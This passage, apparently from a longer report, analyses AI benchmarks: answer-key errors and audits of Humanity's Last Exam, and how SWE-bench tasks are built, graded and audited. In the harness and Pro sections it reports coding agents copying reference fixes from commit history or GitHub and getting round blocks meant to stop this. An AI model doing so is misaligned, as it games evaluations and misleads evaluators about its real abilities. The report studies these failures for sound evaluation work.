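| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | Yes |
| Grok 2 | 3.0 | 87 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6 | 82 | No |
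| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5 | 73 | No |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | 13.4 | 80 | No |

The scores were low partly because the filter had removed nearly every question that four of these models could answer. Those four scored above zero mainly because a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time. The filter also made the comparison between models unfair. DeepSeek-R1 finished half a point ahead of o1, but contributors had thrown out the questions o1 could answer and had never tested their questions on R1. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

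"Humanity's Last Exam" said that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. The highest score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is now 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points. Scale Labs ranks a model by counting how many others have a confidence interval entirely above its own. By that rule the leader is alone in first place, and the next five models, with scores from 44.3% to 46.5%, share second.

Scale Labs describes a standard prompt, a confidence estimate and a judge, but no search engine or code interpreter, so these are probably scores without tools. Scores with tools should be listed separately. A code interpreter quickly does calculations that would otherwise take pages, and the organisers chose questions on the assumption that models had no such help. Search changes the exam even more. The organisers used GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar models to screen for searchable questions, and a better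 search agent will find answers that those models missed. It may also find the exam itself, because the questions and answers have been public since 2025. A developer who reports a score with search should say whether the harness blocked pages containing HLE.

HLE's questions fall into eight broad subject areas, and it is tempting to compare models by subject. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested whether the subject scores measure different abilities. They ran 29 models on the text-only multiple-choice questions and fitted a two-parameter model from item response theory, the statistics of exam questions. The chance that a model of ability θ answers item i correctly is

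P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ − b_i)))

where b_i is the item's difficulty and a_i measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. If chemistry were a distinct ability, some models would do better on chemistry than their general ability θ predicts, and the leftover errors on chemistry items would go together. Sharma and colleagues found almost no such pattern. Leftover correlations were nearly the same within subjects as between them, and subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the results.

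So if one model leads another on HLE chemistry and trails on HLE physics, the most likely explanation is chance. The finding comes from 29 models trained in broadly similar ways, and a model trained specially on chemistry might produce a different result. Sharma and colleagues also think this part of HLE may not separate the strongest models well.

### Why the filter collects wrong keys

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the stored answer is wrong. The filter doesn't distinguish between these cases, and it lets through nearly every question with a wrong stored answer, because a model that solves the problem correctly won't match that answer.

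A strict filter can greatly increase the share of questions with wrong answer keys. About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed, or 18.6%. Suppose that 5% of the attempts had a wrong key and that all of those passed. They would make up 27% (0.05/0.186) of the questions sent to the reviewers, more than five times their original share. The 5% is invented, and some attempts were probably repeated tries at one question, so this only illustrates the scale. The filter also increases the share of ambiguous questions and of questions that the model answered correctly but the judge marked wrong. The reviewers' instructions include a warning about this last kind and a request to check that the model had really been wrong.

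Human review could have brought the error rate back down, but a reviewer can't solve a problem in five minutes if it was written to be too hard for the best models. The prizes also worked against accuracy. A contributor who made an honest mistake saw every model fail and had good reason to think the question was excellent.

GPQA's procedure also favours hard questions, but two experts had to work out the answer to a question themselves before it could enter Diamond. HLE had no equivalent step before its release. Having each of 13,000 questions solved twice would have been expensive, and only a handful of people may be able to solve some of them.

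### The audits of HLE's answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, examined HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions and concluded that 29% of the answers (±3.7 points) conflicted with published research. FutureHouse combined human reviewers with AI-supported analysis, then released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

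The organisers also ran their own audits. Before the release, experts from American research universities checked 300 questions, and the original contributors could reply to objections. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems and drew another 300. Experts disagreed with the answer key on an estimated 15.4% of the public set, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 20% for a sample of 300. In a later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's work, the rate was about 18%.

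Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from how each side counted. If one dissenting expert is enough to reject a question, the organisers' 18% becomes 25%. The organisers argue for several reviewers and a right of reply, because one reviewer sometimes missed a decisive fact that another knew, such as a finding in a decades-old paper. They also included questions based on contributors' own unpublished experiments, which reviewers can't confirm by searching the literature. Some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer will reject them.

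These are fair points about whether the contributor was right, but they are weaker as a defence of the exam. Phan and colleagues promise that each solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and a question that splits a panel of experts doesn't meet that standard, even if the contributor is correct. A right of reply also gives the final say to someone with a prize or authorship at stake. When judging how far to trust an HLE score in chemistry or biology, it seems reasonable to assume that between a fifth and a quarter of the items are unreliable.

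The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they correct as reports come in. For the release of 17 September 2026, they also swapped some easy questions for harder ones from the held-out set. This improves the exam but makes scores harder to compare, because an unchanged model can drop several points between versions. A quoted HLE-Rolling score therefore needs the date of the version.

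### HLE-Verified

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted every question eight times. In-house experts then used these reviews and the models' attempts to make the decisions, and confirmed 668 questions without changes.

Two expert teams worked separately on corrections for items that looked repairable, and models suggested more. The in-house experts then picked or combined these corrections, producing 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are "uncertain", because experts disagreed or nobody available had the knowledge to decide. Many of these are in engineering and the humanities, where Zhai and colleagues did not attempt repairs. As a result, the 1,811 confirmed and revised items lean more towards mathematics and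 the natural sciences than the original exam does.

Some of the errors are plain. One answer key placed the cause of a complete paralysis of the third cranial nerve in the reticular formation, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. Other corrections are closer to changes of interpretation. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a faster model drafts tokens and a better model accepts or rejects them. Test-takers had to say how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, which an engineer could defend because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is always, because that is what the algorithm implies in theory.

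Not all of the 1,832 revised items, out of 2,500, had wrong answer keys. Some had faults only in the worked solution, which isn't used in grading. The scores give a better idea of how many of the faults mattered. In the table, the first two columns of figures show accuracy on the text-only questions before and after the revision. The third shows accuracy on the items whose question or answer changed, in their new form. The last is calculated from the paper's other figures, assuming that a model does equally well on an unchanged item in both versions.

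| Model | HLE (%) | HLE-Verified (%) | Changed items, new form (%) | All other items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 48.5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 47.5 | 32 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 43.1 | 24 |

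Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gains as 7 to 10 points, though their table shows DeepSeek-V3.2 gaining 11.5. On the changed items alone, the gains were 30 to 40 points. If a 30-point gain on those items produced an 8-point gain overall, they must make up about a quarter of the exam. That is close to FutureHouse's figure and well above the organisers' 15.4%, although a changed item did not necessarily have a wrong answer key.

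The revision broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged, though the gaps between them shifted. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7 points to 5, and Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5 points to 2, while DeepSeek-V3.2's lead over Grok 4.1 Fast grew from 5 points to 7. Calibration also improved, with GPT-5.2's error falling from 45 to 36. A model that gives a right answer with high confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong, so some of the overconfidence in earlier HLE results came from errors in the key.

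### Whether model-assisted repair favours models

HLE-Verified used models at almost every stage. In the repair stage, one prompt gives a model the question, the old answer key and earlier models' responses, and has it propose the correct answer. Another has a model choose between candidate repairs. If the experts tended to accept what the models proposed, the new answer keys would partly reflect the models' own answers, and models would score higher on them.

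The checking stage carries a similar risk. An item that strong models consistently fail could go back to the experts, but this would not catch an item whose wrong answer key matches a mistake that models share. The errors that survive this kind of check will therefore tend to raise models' scores.

Zhai and colleagues say that they used models only as a source of evidence, did not count agreement between models as proof, and left every decision to experts. Their results partly fit this account, since the models still fail about half of the repaired items, which would be odd if the keys simply recorded the models' consensus. The group works at Alibaba, which develops Qwen, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors. This is some evidence against favouritism towards one company's models, though comparing models would not reveal a bias towards all of them.

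The last two columns of the table are more worrying. Grok 4.1 Fast gets 43% of the changed items right but only 24% of the others, while Gemini 3 Pro scores almost the same on both. The changed items are much easier for weak models than the rest of the exam, and they hardly separate weak models from strong ones. Answer keys that favoured answers common to many models would produce this pattern.

An innocent explanation also follows from the original filter, which admitted questions with correct keys to HLE only if they were hard, but admitted questions with wrong keys regardless of difficulty. Once the keys are corrected, many of these questions turn out to be ordinary graduate problems that most models can solve. Both explanations predict the same scores, so we can't use them to choose between the two. A direct test would be to give a sample of the faulty questions to experts who see no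 model output, and count how often they arrive at the new key.

Until someone does this, the most likely reading is that the gains are largely real, because FutureHouse and the organisers also found many bad answers, but their exact size is doubtful. An evaluator can reduce the dependence on repairs by also reporting scores on the 668 items that needed none. Those scores are less precise, because with 668 items a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points either way.

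### How wrong keys limit a score

Let w be the share of items with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound items, and m the rate at which it matches wrong keys. Its score is

s = (1 − w)a + wm

A model that knew everything and reasoned perfectly would have a = 1. On short-answer questions it would almost never give the same wrong answer as the key, so m would be close to 0 and its score would be 1 − w. The highest achievable score is therefore about 85% if 15.4% of HLE's keys are wrong, or 75% if a quarter are.

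The formula can also estimate accuracy on the sound items from an overall score. With m at 0, the leaderboard's top score of 54.8% corresponds to 65% of the sound items if w is 15.4%, and to 73% if w is 25%. HLE may therefore have less room left than a score in the fifties suggests. The uncertainty about w changes the estimate by about eight points, four times the margin of error printed beside the score, which covers only the sampling of questions.

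A score above the ceiling would most likely mean that the model had seen the answer key, since it would have to be reproducing some of the key's wrong answers. Evaluators could use HLE's known wrong answers to test for contamination, because a model that reproduces one digit for digit has probably not worked it out. A match is weaker evidence on multiple-choice items, where lucky guesses are common, and on errors that any careless solver would make.

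### What closed questions show about research

A high score on either exam is evidence that a model has specialised knowledge and can reason from it to a definite result. That ability is useful in itself, and in 2023 it was far from obvious that models would acquire it. If a model that scores 94% on GPQA Diamond fails at graduate chemistry, the cause isn't a lack of textbook knowledge.

Research also involves finding a question worth asking, noticing when it is badly posed, and working for weeks without an answer key. HLE's rules exclude most of that work. Every question must have a known, short answer, and reviewers were told to discard questions beginning "Give a proof of" or "Explain why" because they couldn't be graded automatically. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously.

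The best score on the HLE leaderboard is 54.8%, but a middling score doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to do research. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) mention AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and also find that leading models still sometimes fail elementary tasks. Much of HLE consists of scattered facts that a mathematician doesn't need, such as the tendons of a hummingbird's tail. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do research will learn more by giving it a research problem and having specialists check its work.

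HLE is also less useful to an auditor concerned with dangerous abilities, because its organisers banned questions related to weapons of mass destruction. A model's biology score on HLE may hint at how much it knows about neighbouring subjects, but the test leaves out the questions that would matter most for a decision to restrict the model.

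## How SWE-bench sets and grades a coding task

SWE-bench's grader runs the model's code and checks how it behaves. It can't mark the code against a stored answer, as GPQA and HLE do with short answers, because many different pieces of code can solve the same problem. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from repairs that programmers had already made to 12 popular Python projects.

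### The parts of a software repair

Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, a folder that also records past changes. Many repositories are public, mostly on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a fault or wants a new feature writes an issue, a note to the people who maintain the project. A programmer with a solution sends a pull request, which proposes changes. The changes make up a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add. If the maintainers accept the pull request, they merge it into the project.

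Most projects also have unit tests, short programs that run one piece of the code and check the result. A test of an addition function might give it 2 and 3 and fail if the result isn't 5. Programmers rerun the tests after every change to check that they haven't broken anything. SWE-bench depends on another habit of careful programmers, which is to add a new test with each repair that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

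### From an issue to a benchmark item

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that Django accepted usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line of text. Django checks each username against a pattern that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ends in `$`, which normally marks the end of the text, but in Python `$` also matches just before a final newline. Grosse suggested starting the pattern with `\A` and ending it with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

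The programmer who made the repair found that the old start of the pattern already worked, and changed only the end. The merged patch, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, makes this change in two places, once for plain English usernames and once for usernames in any alphabet:

```
- regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+ regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
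```

Django's tests also changed, and the Linux distribution Debian archives old and new copies of the test file. In Debian's *test_validators.py* for Django 1.11, the usernames that Django must reject include "o'connell" but none with a newline. In Debian's *test_validators.py* for Django 4.2, both lists of bad usernames also include "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. The old code fails the new tests because it accepts that name, while the repaired code rejects it and passes.

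Jimenez and colleagues turned each pull request into a benchmark item by separating its changes to the tests from its changes to the program. The program changes became the reference solution, or "gold patch". The task text is the issue's title and description, plus any comments older than the pull request's first commit (saved change), so that later discussion wouldn't give the solution away. They then ran every test in the affected test files once before and once after applying the reference solution. A test that failed the first time and passed the second is a fail-to-pass test, and one that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test. In the Django item, the two username tests are fail-to-pass, and the tests of password length in the same file are pass-to-pass.

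Jimenez and colleagues started with 93,139 pull requests. Only 11,407 had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the tests. After the trial runs, 2,294 remained. The researchers discarded items that wouldn't install or had no fail-to-pass test. They also tried to remove items whose tests used function names that first appeared in the reference solution, since a programmer working from the issue alone would be unlikely to guess those names. On average, an issue has 195 words, the repository has 438,000 lines of code and the reference solution changes 33 lines.

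### How the grader marks a patch

For the Django item, the model gets Grosse's report and the repository as it was before the repair, but not the new tests or the reference solution. It then writes a patch. The grader restores the old repository, adds the new tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The model solves the item only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A missing test result counts as a failure, and so does a patch that the grader still can't apply after one automatic attempt to fix its format. The score is the percentage of items solved.

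The model's patch doesn't have to resemble the reference solution. Grosse's version, with `\A` at the start, would also pass. A patch that made Django reject every username would satisfy the newline check but fail overall, because the same tests require Django to accept "joe" and "René". A patch that corrected only one of the two patterns would score zero, because SWE-bench gives no partial credit.

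This makes SWE-bench much harder to pass by luck than a multiple-choice exam. The median task has 51 tests for existing behaviour, but the tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought to check. Jimenez and colleagues warn that passing tests doesn't guarantee reliable code, and report that models' code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's.

### What Verified and Pro were meant to repair

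By August 2024, the best systems solved 20% of SWE-bench, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argues that some of the remaining items were unfair. In one, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its options. The hidden test passes only if the function gives a warning in the exact words the developers agreed on in a pull request discussion that the model never sees.

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen items. Three developers independently gave each item two ratings from 0 to 3, one for how underspecified the issue was and one for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. An item was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if reviewers flagged another serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the items. OpenAI then chose 500 of the rest, keeping as many of the hardest as possible,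 and published them as SWE-bench Verified. Some tests had failed only because of how the evaluator's computer was set up, so OpenAI also released a harness that runs each item in a container, a sealed software environment.

The rule probably discarded many sound items. If each reviewer wrongly flagged a sound item one time in ten, the rule would remove 27% of them. OpenAI accepted this in exchange for more confidence in the items it kept. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy items, but scores also rose among items of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded items had been unfair.

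The selection also narrowed what the benchmark covers. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% of the items are bug fixes and nearly half come from Django. The reviewers estimated that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Those estimates may be too low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had engineers try four items rated at under 15 minutes, and the items took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four items are too few to correct the estimates, and the engineers may have taken longer because they didn't know the code.

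Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, which also co-organised HLE, designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to have larger, more varied tasks and code that models were less likely to have seen in training. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Pro excludes such small edits, so the Django repair wouldn't qualify. Pro's reference solutions average 107 lines across four files, and no repository supplies more than 100 tasks.

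SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale AI published 731 of them, which use Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. It keeps another 858 private, to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The other 276 come from private code bought from start-ups, and Scale AI publishes models' scores on these but not the tasks themselves. The public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect these licences to discourage companies from training on the code, but this protection is weaker than secrecy because anyone can still download the code.

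SWE-bench Pro doesn't need an existing issue for each task. Deng and colleagues compared successive versions of a repository, and people wrote or completed the task description. They also added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the function names that the tests expect. These additions should prevent failures like the one over the exact warning text. As Deng and colleagues acknowledge, they also make the task more about following a detailed specification than working out what a user wants.

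GPT-5 solved 41.8% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks but only 15.7% of those from start-ups. The gap could be due to unfamiliar code or harder tasks, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Other successors address different limitations of SWE-bench. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) lists several more successors, including DeepSWE, whose makers wrote 113 new tasks and never merged the solutions into the public projects.

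### What the harness adds

In the first evaluations, a search program chose some files, and the model wrote its whole patch in one reply. Current harnesses, also called scaffolds, let the model work in steps. The model might write a command to search the repository for "UsernameValidator". The harness runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the model submits its work or reaches a limit, such as the 50 turns in Deng and colleagues' evaluations. The model can also write and run its own tests before submitting.

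SWE-agent, the harness that Deng and colleagues used, has a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that checks for basic mistakes, while Terminus-2 provides only a command line. The choice of harness can make a large difference to scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-item subset, with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested several models on Pro's public tasks. The table gives the percentages they solved, as reported in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Codex is OpenAI's coding tool, so CAIS didn't use it with the Claude models.

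| Model | Terminus-2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | 51.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points with Terminus-2, but trails it by 4.3 in the developers' own figures. The standard error of either gap is about 2.6 points if the results are treated as independent, so chance could explain GPT-5.4's lead but is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Switching to Codex alone raises GPT-5.4 nano's score by almost 15 points. Brand and Denain point out that developers optimise their models for some harnesses more than others, so even a shared harness doesn't guarantee a neutral comparison.

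A SWE-bench score measures the model and harness together, so a company choosing a coding assistant should compare the combinations it could buy. An auditor checking for dangerous abilities has more reason to test with the strongest harness available, because users can build or download a better one after the model's release.

The harness also has to prevent the model from finding the solution. A repository's history can contain the fix the model is supposed to write, and CAIS found agents looking it up there or searching for the corrected code online. CAIS now hides the history and blocks GitHub during the test, but warns that stronger models may find ways around these restrictions.

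Scores also depend on time and computing limits. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task, and some slow but successful runs would fail under a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores improved significantly when the group upgraded its harness, software environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch AI also runs only the 484 of the 500 items that it has validated on its own computers, so published scores can be based on different sets of items.

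### One attempt or several

Most published SWE-bench scores are pass@1, meaning one attempt per item. Pass@5, which needs only one success in five attempts, is more generous.

AI-Radar gives both figures for SWE-rebench, a related benchmark with regularly updated tasks. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 52.9% of 48 tasks by the single-attempt measure and 70.8% by pass@5. If every attempt at every task had an independent 52.9% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 98%. Instead, Claude Code failed all five attempts on 14 of the 48 tasks. Repeated attempts help with tasks that the model can sometimes solve, but many of its failures aren't due to chance.

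A programmer with five candidate patches doesn't have the hidden tests to show which one works. Some harnesses generate several patches, choose one by running their own tests or using a judge, and submit only that one. The score fairly measures that system, but not a single attempt by the model, and it costs several times as much to produce. Brand and Denain recommend following single-attempt scores because they are closer to what users of coding tools get. SWE-bench's main leaderboard mixes simple systems with ones that make several attempts, while a separate "Bash Only" ranking compares the models themselves.

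### Scores since 2023

Claude 2 did best in the first paper's main test, solving 1.96% of the original benchmark. More than half of its patches failed to apply to the code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave the model exactly the files that the real repair had changed, it solved 4.8%, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

According to OpenAI, scores on Verified rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 to 74.9% in mid-2025 and 80.9% by early 2026. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* attributes the 80.9% to Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Better models account for much, but not all, of the rise from 2% to 81%. Changing the items alone doubled GPT-4o's score, and a better harness multiplied GPT-4's score on Lite by ten.

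Scores have since approached the maximum. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all using the Mini-SWE-agent harness. The first and third scores differ by four items. Vals AI has archived the benchmark.

Pro still leaves more room for improvement, but how much depends on which score is used. In June 2026, Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* listed three leading results: 80.3% for Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness, 59.1% for GPT-5.4 in Scale AI's standard harness, and 47.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the private start-up code.

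## What audits of SWE-bench found

Programmers wrote most of SWE-bench's hidden tests to check their own fixes. The tests can therefore fail a different fix that works equally well, or pass one that is incomplete. In 2026, several groups audited the benchmark to measure how often this happens.

### Tests that fail correct repairs

In February 2026, OpenAI re-examined the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 items that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the 138 items (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable person or model.

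In 49 items the tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the code. One of them, pylint-4551, involves a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user asked for the diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The programmer who made the repair put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name but the task text never mentions. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails, because the test file stops with an import error before any test runs.

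Another 26 items had tests that were too broad, checking behaviour that the task text doesn't describe. One example is sympy-18199, from a mathematics library, where one pull request corrected three separate faults in a function that solves equations such as xⁿ = a (mod p). The task text describes only one of them, that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven items had various other problems.

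### What models had memorised

If all 82 faulty items were impossible, no model could score above 83.6% on Verified. Claude Opus 5 has the top score on Vals AI's list, 97.0%, so it failed only 15 items and must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have passed some by guessing function names from a project's naming conventions. It probably passed many of the others from memory, because the repairs have been public for years and OpenAI found signs of memorisation in earlier models.

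OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one item require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task text doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a note that Django may have added this setting around version 4.1, which is correct and documented in Django's release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every item in Verified. GPT-5 had the task text, the reference solution and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of the repair or the task text for at least some items.

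Gemini 3 Flash received only the label of the Django username item described in the previous section. It wrote both changes to the pattern, with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another Django issue, about a database query made when the username is missing, and produced the exact lines of the repair. Those lines also check for a missing password, which was not in the fragment.

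The Claude example is weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a few lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but the repair deletes those lines. They were in Astropy's published code before the repair, and anyone who attempts the item can see them in the repository. Claude had evidently memorised part of Astropy, but the quotation doesn't show that it knew the repair.

OpenAI doesn't report how many items each model succeeded on in the recall tests, so we can't use them to work out how many points of a score come from memory. But the tests do show that a Verified score can't be read as performance on unfamiliar problems.

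### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Tests can also be too easy to pass. In March 2026, METR published a study of patches that had passed. Four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 items, much as they would review ordinary pull requests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch and asked them not to mark patches down for lacking new tests.

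Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

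The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on 47 patches. The 95% interval for the human acceptance rate runs from about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate for the model with 34% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. But METR got a similar result when it counted every patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptance, so fussiness about final details can't explain most of the gap. The maintainers' complaints ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the reported problem.

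METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code, since each had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not revise its work after a reviewer's comments. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems. The study used one harness, and its newest model dates from 2025. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. METR found signs that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

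The study suggests that a model scoring 60% on the benchmark may resolve less than 60% of the issues in a company's backlog. The size of the gap is unknown for the models of late 2026.

### Three estimates of the error rate in Verified

Three groups have looked for unfair items in Verified, and their results are far apart.

| Who checked | Items checked | How they chose the items | Unfair items found |
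|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 | From 85 that five leading systems all failed | 14 |
| METR | 27 | A model's patch had failed the tests | 1 |
| OpenAI | 138 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 |

Brand and Denain applied their error rate of 14 in 40 to all the items that the five systems had failed, which gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. The estimate rose to 10% when they assumed similar problems in items that only one or two of the systems had solved. They published a range of 5 to 10%. The 82 items that OpenAI found faulty are 16.4% of all 500. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover 362 of the items, some of which are probably faulty too.

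The choice of items explains only part of the difference. Brand and Denain also looked at hard items, and found faults in 35%, compared with OpenAI's 59%. Chance is unlikely to produce a 24-point gap with samples of this size. OpenAI had at least six engineers look at each item, and more reviewers find more faults. The error rate also depends on how serious an objection must be to count, as it does with the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam.

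METR instead had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests and say whether they would have accepted them anyway. This count misses items with unfair tests if the model's patch was also wrong for some other reason, which was probably common with older models. The sample was also small and not random. The 95% Wilson interval for 1 in 27 runs from about 1% to 18%, so METR's result doesn't contradict either of the others.

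OpenAI's 16% is therefore the best available minimum for the share of items on which a correct repair can fail. The share of a model's failures that are unfair depends on the model. A weak model fails mostly through its own mistakes, while a model that fails only 15 items may be failing mostly faulty ones.

### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned Verified in February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, an independent reviewer who had checked 100 random Pro tasks with Claude's help warned that Pro was much worse, mainly because its tests were too lenient. One task was to let people register for a forum with only an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an address. Another task's tests wrongly required the condition "is not one of" to be false for a number that wasn't in the list.

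OpenAI followed in July 2026 with its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

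Many of the faults were like those in Verified. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task text specifies one space and the hidden test requires two. But in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was lenient tests, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. Both numbers are probably too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that lets bad patches through produces few failures. The independent reviewer's random sample avoided this bias, though a review by one person working with a language model is weaker evidence than reviews by five engineers per task.

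#### How scores rose anyway

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though no model could have scored above 70% if 30% of the tasks had been impossible. Lenient tests explain only part of this, by making some tasks easier. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, about 69 of them broken mainly because of lenient tests. The other 180 had tests or instructions that should have made a correct repair fail, so the model must have passed at least 36 of those. Using the agents' count, it must have passed at least 26.

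Copying explains part of the rest. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had taken solutions from a project's commit history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks is almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark.

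#### Pro after repairs

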